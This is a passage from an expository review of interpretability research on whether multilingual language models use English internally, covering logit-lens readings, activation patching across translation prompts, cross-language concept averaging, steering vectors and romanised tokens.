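Fujii and colleagues compared the pair only by performance. The added vocabulary made little difference overall, but it lowered summarisation scores by about 5–15%. *Large Vocabulary Size Improves Large Language Models* (2024), by contrast, reports that replacing Llama-2 7B's vocabulary with a Japanese one of 100,000 tokens improved its commonsense reasoning in Japanese after training on 100 billion tokens of Japanese data. Neither result shows which language the lens would find. The 13B version of Swallow without added tokens is public, as tokyotech-llm's *Swallow-13b-NVE-hf*, so other researchers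 could compare the pair with word probes, but no such comparison appears to have been published.

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach, keeping the vocabulary balanced and varying the data. They built the tokenizers from equal amounts of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and trained small models on mixtures of these languages in which English made up between 20% and 90% of the text. They then used a second network to break the models' computations into features, which are patterns that become active on certain inputs, and measured how evenly each feature responded to the five languages.

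Harrasse and colleagues found that features in their 12-layer models were most multilingual in the middle layers whatever the mixture of training languages, even when it included no English. Languages can therefore share features without English dominating the training data. But Harrasse and colleagues allow that in models trained mostly on English, the shared features may still lie closer to English words, and their measure doesn't show which word the logit lens would return.

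*Double Trouble* (2026) reports more direct evidence that the mixture changes the middle layers. In matched models with 310 million parameters, adding a second training language changed how English concepts were arranged. The change was larger than the variation between English-only training runs and, on average, peaked in the middle layers. Its direction differed between added languages, but each bilingual condition had only one run. These results support the idea that training data affects internal representations, but not the claim that more Japanese text makes the lens return Japanese words.

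A larger series of training runs could test that kind of claim. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes 100-billion-token runs whose English share ranges from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. Languages such as Czech, Bulgarian and Kazakh make up the rest in fixed proportions. If the runs use the same tokenizer, a word probe could measure how the English score changes with the data while the vocabulary stays fixed. If the English phase were as strong at 10% English as at 90%, it would be hard to attribute to the amount of English in the training text.

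## Swapping hidden states between prompts

A hidden state can contain information that has little influence on the model's answer. *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) gives an example from Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google, translating English sentences. After layer 24, features of its hidden state clearly distinguish runs that should produce Norwegian Nynorsk from runs that should produce Swedish. But replacing the state in a Nynorsk run with one from a Swedish run rarely switched the translation to Swedish. For this pair and for Ukrainian and Russian, only 6–7% of translations switched, compared with 0–3% without the replacement.

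The same could be true of an English word that the logit lens finds in a middle layer. The lens can't settle the question, because it leaves the model's own computation unchanged. Activation patching intervenes in that computation. The researcher runs the model on a donor prompt, saves the hidden state after layer *j*, and inserts it into a run on a recipient prompt:

$$h_{i}^{(j)}(\text{recipient}) \leftarrow h_{i'}^{(j)}(\text{donor})$$

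Here *i* and *i′* are the positions in the two prompts. The remaining layers then finish the recipient run with the inserted state. If the answer changes, those layers must have used something that differs between the two states.

The later layers can still draw on every other position in the recipient prompt, so the answer combines information already in the donor state with information the later layers add from those positions. Repeating the test at every layer shows where in the network each piece of information reaches the swapped position.

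### The book and lemon experiment

Dumas and colleagues applied this method to the translation prompts of Wendler and colleagues, but used five worked examples instead of four. The donor prompt asks for the Italian translation of a German word, such as *Buch* ("book"). The recipient prompt asks for the Chinese translation of a French word with a different meaning, such as *citron* ("lemon"). They copied the state at the final quotation mark, one layer at a time. The model was Llama-2 7B, whose 32 layers they number from 0 to 31.

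The model could answer with either concept in either language. Averaged over 200 prompt pairs, the likely answer changed twice as the copied state came from later layers:

| Layer of the copied state | Likely answer | Source of the concept | Source of the output language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 (Chinese for "lemon") | Recipient | Recipient |
| 12–16 | *limone* (Italian for "lemon") | Recipient | Donor |
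| 17–31 | *libro* (Italian for "book") | Donor | Donor |

A state copied from layer 14 replaces everything that the recipient run had computed at the quotation mark. The model then answers in Italian, so the donor state must already have contained the output language. But the answer means "lemon", so the donor state did not yet determine the concept, and later layers took it from the position of *citron*. From about layer 17, the donor state determines both. Dumas and colleagues conclude that the model fixes the output language before the concept. The Chinese word for "book", 书, never became likely in this experiment, as one would expect if no state contains the concept without the language.

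The boundaries are approximate, since the concept seems to reach the last position gradually over layers 16 to 20. Dumas and colleagues checked the later boundary by inserting the donor's final state into a prompt that repeats tokens, so that the model would name whatever the state contained. The model could produce the Italian word for the donor's concept from layer 16 on.

Copying before layer 12 makes no difference because at those layers the last state reflects the prompt's layout but not yet the translation task. The model still answered 柠檬 after copies from layers 0 to 11 even when the donor prompts were random words in random languages, which define no task.

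Layer 16 is the middle of the model, roughly where Wendler and colleagues saw the English score start to rise. If both results reflect the same event, the English word becomes readable when the concept reaches the last position. By then, the state already contains the instruction to answer in Italian, so the lack of an output language would not explain why the English word is readable.

The separation is less clear in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, where the stage at which "lemon" came out in Italian was smaller. Dumas and colleagues suggest that these models compute the language and the concept in overlapping layers. The experiment also used only one combination of languages, so it can't show whether an instruction to answer in Chinese would appear in the hidden states as early as one to answer in Italian. Swapping the roles of the two prompts would test this.

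In *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?*, an earlier version of the study, Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) also tracked the English words for both concepts. They report no range of layers in which an English word was the likely answer. This doesn't decide between the pivot reading and the concept-space reading, because a state that contained the English word "book" and an instruction to answer in Italian would also lead to *libro*.

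### Averaging a concept across languages

Two explanations fit the order of language and concept. Under the first hypothesis, the model represents the two separately, for example as the sum of a concept part and a language part:

$$z_{C,\ell} = z_C + z_\ell$$

The model then needs one mechanism for each output language to turn a concept into a word. Under the second hypothesis, concept and language are entangled, so the state represents "book in German" as a unit, and the model needs a separate translation mechanism for every directed pair of languages. Ten languages would require 90 translation mechanisms instead of ten output mechanisms.

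To distinguish the two hypotheses, Dumas and colleagues moved the intervention to the last token of the word to be translated, copying the states at the end of *Buch* to the end of *citron*. They copied the states at a chosen layer and all later ones, because the last position collects the concept over several layers. When the copying started at any layer from 0 to 15, the model gave a high probability to 书 ("book"), the donor's concept in the recipient's output language. Both hypotheses predict this result. When the copying started after layer 15, the last position had already collected "lemon".

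Next, they averaged the states of one concept over several donor prompts. The input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. The recipient prompt still translated from French to Chinese. If concept and language add up as in the equation above, averaging over *k* prompts preserves the concept part:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

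If they are entangled, Dumas and colleagues argue, the average would mix several incompatible representations and make 书 less likely. But 书 became more likely than with a single donor prompt. The paper plots this gain without giving a number for it. A control that averaged over five German-to-Italian prompts with different worked examples brought no gain, so the improvement must come from combining languages, not just from averaging more states. Dumas and colleagues compare the effect to a majority vote, in which languages that represent the concept well compensate for those that don't. The gain also appeared in Llama-2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya-23 8B.

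This is good evidence against complete entanglement, but partial entanglement remains possible. If the German and Spanish representations of a book differ only slightly, their average could be close enough to both to work well. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that finer probing might reveal subtler connections between concept and language.

English was not among the averaged languages, as either input or output, so the model can carry a concept from several languages into Chinese without an English word in any of the prompts. However, Chinese was both one of the input languages and the language of the answer, so one of the averaged states came from a prompt that contained the correct answer, 书. This could account for some of the improvement.

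Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, used a stricter design that left English and both of the recipient prompt's languages out of the average. For a recipient prompt from French to English, this left 42 combinations of Spanish, Chinese, Polish, Russian, Estonian, Finnish and Cantonese. They tested 256 pairs of nouns on EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages, and counted an answer as correct only if the whole word matched. For most language pairs, inserting the average gave accuracy similar to or better than ordinary translation of the same word. When the answer was in Chinese, the average still included Cantonese, so some overlap in written words probably remains. Russian answers avoid that problem, though the gains from patching were smaller for Russian than for Chinese or English.

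Körner and colleagues also had native speakers classify the answers, and found that a higher score doesn't always mean better translation. The French *avocat* can mean "lawyer" or "avocado". The model normally translated it as "avocado", but with the averaged state it answered "attorney", which matched the word list. Averaging over languages had removed the sense that other languages express with a different word. In another case, the model copied the French *tour* into English unchanged, but translated it correctly as "tower" after patching. Some of the improvement that Dumas and colleagues saw may have similar causes, although their list of synonyms and picturable objects would reduce the number of ambiguous cases.

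When the test was repeated on 26 versions of EuroLLM saved during training, the averaged states already worked in early versions. The share of completely wrong answers stayed mostly stable or fell as training continued. When the model didn't give the expected word, it more often gave a related one, such as "dress" for "skirt", than a completely wrong one. A shared representation can therefore contain part of a word's meaning before the model can reliably produce the exact word from it.

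Dumas and colleagues also tested whether a model could use an averaged state to write a definition rather than a single word. They gave it a list of words with definitions, inserted the averaged state of a new concept at the end of the last word, and let the model write the definition. They then used a separate language model to score how similar the result was to definitions in BabelNet, the dictionary they had also used for synonyms. The definitions scored about as well as, or better than, those the model wrote when given the word itself. Averages over several languages scored slightly better than states from one. The donor prompts contained no English when the definition was in English or Chinese, but some of those for French definitions used English input words. A definition may score well for being on the right topic even when its details are wrong.

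### Two routes for copying

These experiments concern translation, where the model needs the meaning of a word. But when Llama-2 repeats a Chinese word, the Chinese score rises along with the English score or faster, and both readings of the English phase need a separate route for copying to explain this. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied attention heads, the components of a layer that move information between positions, in Llama-2 7B and three other models, and found evidence of two copying routes. Some heads copy the next token, while others attend to the last token of a multi-token word and copy the word as a unit.

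Feucht and colleagues switched off each group of heads by replacing its output with its average over unrelated text. Without the token heads, Llama-2 could no longer copy random tokens, but it could still translate. Switching off the word heads made it translate poorly, though it could still copy random tokens. It could copy English words with either group switched off. When they switched off 32 token heads and asked the model to copy a sentence, it paraphrased it instead.

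They argue that the word heads carry meanings that don't depend on a language. The token heads could explain the repetition results, since they can copy 花 from earlier in the prompt to the answer without using its meaning. Switching them off during the repetition task would test this. If the explanation is correct, the Chinese score should rise later and the English phase should look more like the one in the translation task.

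### The order in factual recall

In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) used activation patching on factual statements such as "The capital of France is" to separate the relation (capital), the subject (France) and the output language. They tested XGLM 7.5B, EuroLLM 9B and mT5-xl. The first two are decoder-only models like Llama-2, while mT5 processes the prompt with one stack of layers and generates the answer with another. The data covered English and ten other languages, although XGLM and EuroLLM recalled too few facts in some of them for analysis.

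They copied the state at the last position, always from an English donor prompt. In certain middle layers of XGLM and EuroLLM, the answer combined information from both prompts:

| Donor prompt | Recipient prompt | Answer | Information already in the donor state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | The language spoken in Germany is | Berlin | The relation |
| France's capital is | *El idioma oficial de Francia es* ("The official language of France is") | *París*, in Spanish | The relation, but not the output language |
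| France's capital is | *La capital de Alemania es* ("The capital of Germany is") | Berlin, in English | The output language, but not the answer |

The Spanish answer "París" came from earlier layers than the English answer "Berlin". Fierro and colleagues infer that the relation reaches the last position before the output language does, and that the model then applies both to the subject to find the answer. In mT5, the relation and the language arrived at about the same layers.

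Fierro and colleagues and Dumas and colleagues both describe these orders as opposite, but they compare different things. A relation such as "capital of" specifies what to look up, much as the instruction in a translation prompt specifies the task. The concept in a translation prompt determines the answer itself. Both studies find that the output language comes before the answer. The relation has no exact counterpart in the book and lemon experiment, because both of its prompts are translation prompts.

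Using only English donors is a more serious limitation. If models prepare to answer in English earlier than in other languages, the output language could appear earlier in this experiment than it would with Spanish or Arabic donors.

### English before the content

Qian and Scherrer found that English does behave differently. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, then copied the last state of the successful run into the unsuccessful one. For example, the donor prompt might be to translate a sentence from Hindi into English, and the recipient prompt to translate the same sentence from Kashmiri into Chinese. They used 22 such combinations of translation directions, and nine language pairs in a multiple-choice reading test. The models were Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, all without instruction tuning.

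A successful state could help because it contains the content of the sentence or because it contains a general signal about the task. Qian and Scherrer separated these effects by comparing four interventions:

- the donor state for the same sentence;
- the donor state for a different sentence;
- the average of all the donor states, rescaled to the usual length;
- the average difference between successful and unsuccessful states, added to the recipient's own state.

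Only the same-sentence donor contains the particular content of the sentence being translated. For donors that translated into English, all four interventions had almost no effect in Gemma before layer 15. At layer 16, all four raised the similarity to the English reference translation by about 28 to 32 points on a 100-point scale. Whether the donor had translated the same sentence made no measurable difference. At layer 16, the interventions could therefore transfer the output language but not the content.

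The content followed one layer later. With same-sentence donors, accuracy in the reading test rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. With donors from other questions, it levelled off at about 26%, close to chance with four options. Translation changed at the same layer. When both prompts had the same output language, same-sentence donors improved the translation at layer 17, while donors from other sentences made it worse.

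Donors that translated into most languages other than English mostly had their effect at layers 22 to 24, and a smaller one. With a Chinese donor and a Khmer recipient, up to 44% of the outputs switched to Chinese, compared with 68–94% for donors that translated into English. The other two models showed the same order at different depths:

| Model | Number of layers | Switch to English | Content | Choice between closely related languages |
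|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The stages are less distinct in Llama-3.1, where the switch to English builds up over layers 10 to 13 and same-sentence donors already have a small advantage at layer 13.

Qian and Scherrer then applied the logit lens to the prompts from the patching tests. They worked with full sentences and had no single target word to score, so they added up the probabilities of tokens in a given script, of characters that distinguish two related languages, and of English function words such as articles. In Gemma, when the prompt asked for a translation from English into Nynorsk, English function words rose from 1% of the probability at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% at layer 33. For a translation into Russian, Cyrillic tokens stayed at or below 10% until layer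 23, reached 38% at layer 24 and ended at 97%. Chinese characters also rose at layer 24.

They interpret this as the middle layers preparing by default for English, or another widely used language in the Latin script, before later layers set the actual target language. The patching results alone don't establish such a default. If the state at layer 16 favoured English as much in a Chinese run as in an English run, copying one into the other should change little. The large effect shows that the two states differ, and that an instruction to answer in English takes effect earlier than most other instructions. The evidence that runs with other target languages pass through English comes from the lens. The source sentences in the examples above are in English, so some of the English probability may come from the prompt.

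The early effect of Latin-script languages may also explain why Dumas and colleagues found the output language before the concept. Their donor prompts in the book and lemon experiment asked for Italian. A donor that asked for Chinese might have changed the output language only after the concept. The model may still determine the languages with late effects earlier than those effects suggest, because the label with the language's name remains in the recipient prompt, and later layers may read it again and override the donor. Qian and Scherrer caution that their curves show what information is available in the last state, not where the model computes it.

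### The English signal after patching

The averaging experiments partly support the concept-space reading. They show that models can use information about a concept from several languages to name it in another, even when no prompt contains English. This would be hard to explain if each pair of languages required its own translation mechanism.

The results don't exclude an English pivot, though. Even with no English in the prompts, Llama-2 might convert *Buch* and its Dutch and Russian equivalents into the English word "book" internally. The average state would then contain "book", and inserting it would work just as well.

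Körner and colleagues tested this possibility more directly with a control in which they inserted states from prompts where EuroLLM copied an English word. If the shared form were the English word, these states should work at least as well as the multilingual average. When the answer was in Chinese or Russian, they worked as well as the average or worse. But English made up at most half of EuroLLM's training text, so the result may not apply to Llama-2. In OLMo-2 7B, which was trained on English data, states from English copying generally worked better than the multilingual average, although this test covered only English answers.

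A shared concept representation can also exist alongside an English-leaning lens output, because the lens compares the state with token vectors before later layers have applied the output language. Suppose the concept of a book contributes a logit of 10 to "book", 8 to *libro* and 7 to 书, while all other tokens are negligible. In the middle layers, the state also contains the output language, but in a form that doesn't affect these logits. The last layers convert it into 6 extra points for the word in that language:

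| State | "book" | *libro* | 书 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, any output language | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| Last layer, Italian output | 2% | 98% | 0.1% |
| Last layer, Chinese output | 5% | 1% | 95% |

The lens returns "book" in the middle layers in every case. Patching the concept would still change the answer correctly in Italian and Chinese, because the last layers use the shared contribution rather than the English word. A model that really does pivot through English could produce the same table, so agreement between the lens and patching doesn't show which mechanism the model uses.

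A more direct test would change only the part of the state that makes "book" readable. The vectors for "book" and 书 probably overlap, so removing the whole "book" direction could also directly lower the probability of 书. To avoid this, a researcher would have to remove only the part of the "book" direction that is perpendicular to the 书 vector. If 书 then became much less likely, the later layers would depend on something specific to the English word. If the probability of 书 didn't change, "book" would be readable in the state but not needed for the answer.

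## From single words to sentences and reasoning

A word probe needs a prompt with one right answer, but ordinary text can usually continue in several ways. After "She took a", a model may write "bus", "walk" or "long road trip". Researchers looking for English in the middle layers therefore need another way to decide which decoded tokens correspond to the model's output.

### Open-ended sentences in four languages

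In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar had models generate text and then worked backwards from it. They built a dataset around 72 words, with ten open-ended prompts and ten complete sentences for each word in French, German, Dutch, Mandarin and English. GPT-4o wrote the prompts and sentences, and native speakers corrected them. Each of four models then generated 720 sentences.

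For every word a model wrote, the researchers collected the tokens that the logit lens returned across layers and used a dictionary to pick out the English ones. GPT-4o chose the English word closest in meaning to the written word and graded the match from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (exact translation). A written word counted as passing through English if its match scored 4 or 5. For example, "vessel" earns a 3 as a match for the Dutch *vaas* ("vase"), so it doesn't count. The researchers checked 100 grades by hand.

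The Mandarin results are the easiest to interpret because no Mandarin word is spelled like an English one. The last column gives the average number of tokens per Mandarin word in the dataset.

| Model | Main training languages | Written words with an English match | Tokens per Mandarin word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 (English) | 71% | 1.41 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% | 3.52 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 55% | 1.80 |
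| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 41% | 1.47 |

The share of English falls as the number of training languages rises. Vocabulary can't explain the whole difference, because Gemma and Aya split Mandarin words into nearly the same number of tokens but are at opposite ends of the range of English shares. Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models may also rely more on English, but Aya is half the size of Llama and has the lowest share of English.

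The percentages depend heavily on the grading. A match at any layer is enough, so a model with many layers has many chances to produce one. In a sample from the grading instructions, the decoded words for the Dutch *waarop* ("on which") include "hometown", "spiral", "manner" and "how". The instructions give "how" a 4, so *waarop* counts as English. Grading each written word against a list decoded from a different sentence would show how many matches occur by chance.

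As in the French sentence about a boat, nouns and verbs in other sentences often had an English match, while prepositions, articles and conjunctions rarely did in Llama and Aya. When Llama continued the Dutch *Ze telen hun eigen* ("They grow their own"), the lens returned English equivalents of the verb *kweken* ("grow") but not of the conjunction *en* ("and").

Some of the difference may come from the grading, because grammatical words seldom have exact translations. The French *du* means "of the", so neither "of" nor "the" fully matches it, while a noun such as *soleil* clearly matches "sun". The results therefore support the claim that English content words often appear in the middle layers, but are weaker evidence that the model handles grammar in the language of the text.

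Words spelled the same in two languages add another uncertainty, because a decoded "water" could be English or Dutch. Schut and colleagues therefore report the share of such words separately. They count 14 shared spellings in the word list for Dutch and zero for German, although the German list contains *Hand*, *Bank* and *Radio*. This is presumably because German nouns are capitalized and the comparison was case-sensitive. If they used the same comparison for the generated text, they underestimated the ambiguous share in German.

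Running text also makes it harder to match a decoded word to a written one. In the Dutch example, "growing" appeared in the lens output several tokens before the model wrote *kweken*. Schut and colleagues suggest that the model may plan words in advance in English. An English word decoded at one position may therefore belong to a later part of the sentence. The 2024 prompts avoid this problem because the model must answer immediately.

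### Steering with English sentences

To test whether English-like directions affect the output, Schut and colleagues changed the hidden states while the models wrote. This method, called steering, adds a vector *v* to the state after layer *j*:

$$h^{(j)} \leftarrow h^{(j)} + \gamma v^{(j)}$$

The number γ sets the strength of the steering. The vector for a topic such as love came from subtracting the hidden states for sentences about hate from those for sentences about love. For words without a natural opposite, such as "thermodynamics", the subtracted hidden states came from a general set of sentences. A second vector, such as Dutch minus English, pushed the model toward the desired output language.

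They counted an attempt as successful if the sentence contained the target word and didn't become repetitive or nonsensical. They used five held-out words to set the strength at 5 for the topic and 10 for the language, and they reported results for the best layers. On average, steering worked at 20–40% of layers. The English vectors generally worked best, even for text in other languages, and were the least sensitive to the choice of layer.

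Unlike the lens readings, this is causal evidence. A vector computed from whole English sentences changes what the model writes in Dutch, so the later layers must be able to use it. But the effect could come from the concept those sentences express instead of from an English word.

Topic vectors from different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, which suggests that the languages share much of the content. If two vectors of length 1 have that similarity, one is the sum of a part of length 0.8 along the other and a perpendicular part of length 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The perpendicular part could contain something specific to English or just noise. If the English vectors work better only because they are less noisy, computing all the vectors from more sentences should shrink their advantage.

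The size of the advantage also varies between studies. Schut and colleagues cite 2024 work by Wu and colleagues in which English vectors performed about as well as target-language vectors, or slightly better. Such a small advantage is weak evidence that models must go through English words.

Another of their experiments mixed the hidden states for the same fact in two languages. For the capital of Canada, they combined the states from an English and a Dutch prompt:

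$$h = \alpha h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)h_{\text{English}}$$

As α changed, the language of the answer shifted, while accuracy generally stayed between the values for the two original prompts. If the prompts had stored the fact in incompatible forms, a mixture should often have failed, so the fact appears to be shared. The output language is not neutral, since all four models tended to answer in English.

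### Labelling tokens without a known answer

Grading every word with GPT-4o is expensive, and many studies instead assign decoded tokens to languages automatically. The main methods make different errors:

| Method | How it assigns a token | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Language-identification software | Compares its characters with patterns typical of each language | "An" fits English, French and German |
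| Script count | Looks up the writing system of its characters | 数学 ("mathematics") is both Chinese and Japanese |
| English word list | Checks whether an English dictionary contains it | The Dutch *van* ("of") and *met* ("with") are also English words |

The instructions for GPT-4o include *van* and *met* in their samples of decoded "English" words. GPT-4o could reject them by comparing meanings, but a simple count would add them to the English total.

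*LinguaMap* tries to give the language-identification software longer strings to identify. At each layer, it takes the most probable token at every position of the generated text, joins the tokens into words and identifies the language of each word. By this measure, English dominated in Qwen-3-32B until layer 55, after which the target languages rose. Longer strings should be easier to identify, but each token is a separate guess, so neighbouring tokens at a middle layer may not belong to the same word. The software still divides its probability among the languages when the joined string is meaningless.

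Errors in the logit lens carry over into the language labels. In Bloom-7.1B, *LinguaMap* reports probabilities of 0.4 to 1 for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese up to layer 10, with English below 0.1. The lens often returns the input token in BLOOM, so the early Arabic reading could come from the text the model had just processed. The software cannot distinguish this from an Arabic prediction.

The July 2026 study *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* illustrates the problem with scripts. It describes CAT-Thinking, a version of the Swallow model based on Qwen-3, further trained to write its reasoning in Japanese. The study checked the written reasoning for hiragana, characters used in Japanese but not in Chinese. All of CAT-Thinking's reasoning passed this test, including on tasks with English instructions. An English text that quotes one Japanese phrase would also pass, but the study found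 that CAT-Thinking wrote fully in Japanese.

A decoded token often contains no hiragana, so the same test doesn't work for the middle layers, where the study only separated English from non-English tokens. On science questions in English, Swallow and CAT-Thinking had similar curves until the last few layers, where Swallow shifted to English tokens and CAT-Thinking to non-English ones. Manual inspection found mostly Japanese tokens in CAT-Thinking from the early layers on, but many Chinese ones in Swallow. The similar curves therefore hid a difference in language, which the researcher wanted to measure.

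Measuring at the first token of the reasoning is also a problem because, on these science questions, CAT-Thinking began its reasoning 99.6% of the time with a stock sentence about whether it was permitted to solve the problem. The lens at this position probably captures preparation for that sentence and provides little information about the language the model uses to work on the science.

### Words spelled in Latin letters

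Many languages with their own script are also written in Latin letters. The Hindi word for "water", पानी, becomes *pani*. If a middle layer assigns a high probability to *pani*, a probe whose word list contains only "water" and पानी will miss it, even if the probe classifies English and native-script words perfectly.

Suppose the lens gives 0.40 to "pan" as the beginning of *pani*, 0.20 to "water" and 0.05 to the beginning of पानी. The result depends entirely on what the researcher does with "pan":

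| Treatment of "pan" | English score | Hindi score |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored, as in a list of English and native-script words | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Counted as English, because it is an English word | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Counted as romanised Hindi | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Evidence suggests that models produce such spellings internally. According to *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by Saji and colleagues (2025) found romanised tokens in intermediate layers during translation involving non-Latin languages. The 2026 paper looks for the same effect in transliteration, which means rewriting a word in another script. When Llama-2-13B rewrote the Malayalam word for "tiger", *kaduva*, in the Devanagari script used for Hindi, the lens returned "ka", "adu" and "va" in the middle and upper layers before the Devanagari characters appeared.

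To measure how common this is, Gurgurov and colleagues counted the generation steps at which a romanised piece was the top token with a probability above 0.1. They averaged the counts across 130 Malayalam words for each of five target scripts: Arabic, Telugu, Devanagari, Cyrillic and Greek. In Llama-3.1-8B, romanised pieces appeared in the upper layers for all five scripts, and were more frequent than in the translation, repetition and cloze tasks of the 2025 study. The higher frequency is unsurprising because transliteration depends on a word's sound, which a romanised spelling represents. The rates from this task would therefore overstate the problem for an ordinary translation probe.

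Gurgurov and colleagues also showed that a model can change script without changing language. They copied the outputs of five attention heads from runs on Devanagari text into runs on romanised Hindi. Llama-3.1-8B switched to Devanagari in all cases when they did this at every generated token, and in 36% of cases when they did it only at the first. Counting scripts in the middle layers can therefore give the wrong language even when every character is classified correctly.

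They hypothesise that the Latin script serves as a common basis for writing in different scripts. This fits Qian and Scherrer's finding that Gemma's middle layers seem to prepare for English or another widely used language in Latin letters. Some of what researchers have labelled English in Hindi or Arabic prompts could instead be a preference for Latin letters. Scoring the English, native-script and romanised forms separately would show how much of it is.

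### Whether the reading predicts behaviour

The language decoded from the middle layers has so far been a poor guide to a model's accuracy or the language of its answer. In *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?*, Ozaki and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model performs better when its latent language stays the same from layer to layer. They gave three small models translation exercises and questions about countries in English, Japanese and Chinese. To disturb the latent language, they preceded each question with a description of Japan, China or the United States that filled 20% to 100% of the model's maximum input length.

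They labelled the lens output with language-identification software and calculated a consistency score for each language *v*:

$$S(v) = \frac{\sum_l (P_{l,v}+P_{l+1,v})\,D_l\,I_{l,v}}{\sum_l (P_{l,v}+P_{l+1,v})\,I_{l,v}}$$

Here *P* is the probability of language *v* at a layer, and *D* measures how much the lens probabilities change between layers *l* and *l* + 1. The indicator *I* is 1 if another language leads at layer *l* + 1 and 0 otherwise. The model's overall score is the lowest score of any language, and a lower value is supposed to mean greater consistency. If the hypothesis were right, accuracy would fall as the score rises, giving a correlation near −1.

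The correlations had no common direction. For English questions about countries, preceded by English text, the results were:

| Model | Score, from 20% to 100% added text | Accuracy, from 20% to 100% added text | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-3 1.8B | 0.10 to 0.13 | 22% to 17% | −0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.09 to 0.10 | 33% to 32% | −0.25 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.02 to 0.02 | 29% to 12% | 0.98 |

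Ozaki and colleagues conclude that a consistent latent language is not always necessary for good performance. The data fit this conclusion but can't establish much more. Each correlation uses five points, and Gemma's near-perfect correlation depends on differences too small to see at two decimal places. Longer inserted text can also change both the score and the accuracy, so even a strong correlation wouldn't show that one affects the other.

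The score is also a questionable measure of consistency. It uses only the steps at which the leading language changes. If English led at every layer, both sums for English would be zero and its score would be undefined, even though this is the clearest case of a consistent latent language. A simpler measure, such as the share of layers at which the same language leads, would test the hypothesis more directly.

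Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied three versions of Qwen2.5 trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They cut off the written reasoning at different points and asked for the answer. On school mathematics problems in English, French and Chinese, the largest model answered about 20% correctly on the first attempt without any written reasoning. The researchers take this as a sign of latent reasoning, meaning the model computes the answer in its hidden states.

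Some of these early answers probably came from memory. Liu and colleagues took problems that a model could solve without written reasoning and changed one number in each, which should have changed the answer. Without written reasoning, the models still gave the old answer in roughly 30% of cases in most languages. Liu and colleagues estimate that the old answer was still correct for about a tenth of the edited problems, so the true rate of memorisation is somewhat lower.

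They used the logit lens to follow the rank of the correct answer through the layers and found similar curves in all 11 languages. Because the answers were numerals, which are the same in every language tested, the lens could show when the answer became readable but not whether the model was working in English or Swahili. A word probe can indicate the language because its answers differ between languages, but those answers require little reasoning.

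Liu and colleagues base their case for an "English-centered" pathway on a different measure, the cosine similarity between hidden states for the same problem in English and another language. Similarity was highest for languages with a lot of training text. In German, it was nearly as high when the model got the problem wrong as when it got it right, so it predicted accuracy poorly. It was more closely related to correct answers in Thai. High similarity doesn't show that the hidden states have English words in common in either case.

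Decoded words can also have little to do with the text a model writes. Schut and colleagues found vulgar Dutch words in the lens output when Llama-3.1-70B wrote a harmless Dutch sentence about a woman who enjoys shopping with her friends. They note that such words need not appear in the final text.

The most direct evidence on the output language comes from *LinguaMap*, which retrained only the last two layers of Qwen-3-32B. The test prompts gave instructions in English and the question in another language, and the model was supposed to answer in the language of the question. On a broad set of multiple-choice questions, the model did so 8% of the time before the retraining and 99.6% afterwards, and its accuracy rose from 61% to 74%.

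The retraining left the earlier layers unchanged, so they still produce the same hidden states for the same input. The same middle-layer states can therefore lead to an answer in English or in the target language, depending on the last two layers. The lens readings for the target languages increased substantially only in the late layers, where the decoded tokens are close to the model's final output.

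## Different probes applied to the same hidden states

Most of the evidence for an English phase comes from the logit lens. If Llama-2's middle layers represent French text in English, other methods of identifying a hidden state's language should return English too. In September 2026, Bayazit and colleagues applied several probes to the same hidden states and found that the probes often returned different languages.

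### The word tasks on three models

They first repeated the 2024 word tasks with Llama-2-7B, Aya-23-8B and Apertus-8B. The repetition and cloze tasks each had 414 prompts in six languages, and the translation task had 16,146 prompts in nine. None of the translations were from or into English, but English remained a candidate language.

To rank the models by multilingual ability, Bayazit and colleagues used their accuracy on INCLUDE, a question-answering test in 44 languages:

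| Model | Accuracy on INCLUDE | English alternative in translation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.7% | Often fairly probable across layers |
| Aya-23-8B | 40.1% | Weaker |
| Apertus-8B | 53.1% | Weakest, with the target language rising earlier |

In all three models, the language signal was weak in early layers and clearest in late ones. It was sharpest in the repetition task. The English signal was weaker in models with greater multilingual ability, but the models also differ in training text and vocabulary, so comparing only three can't show which difference is responsible.

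### Continuations from a middle layer

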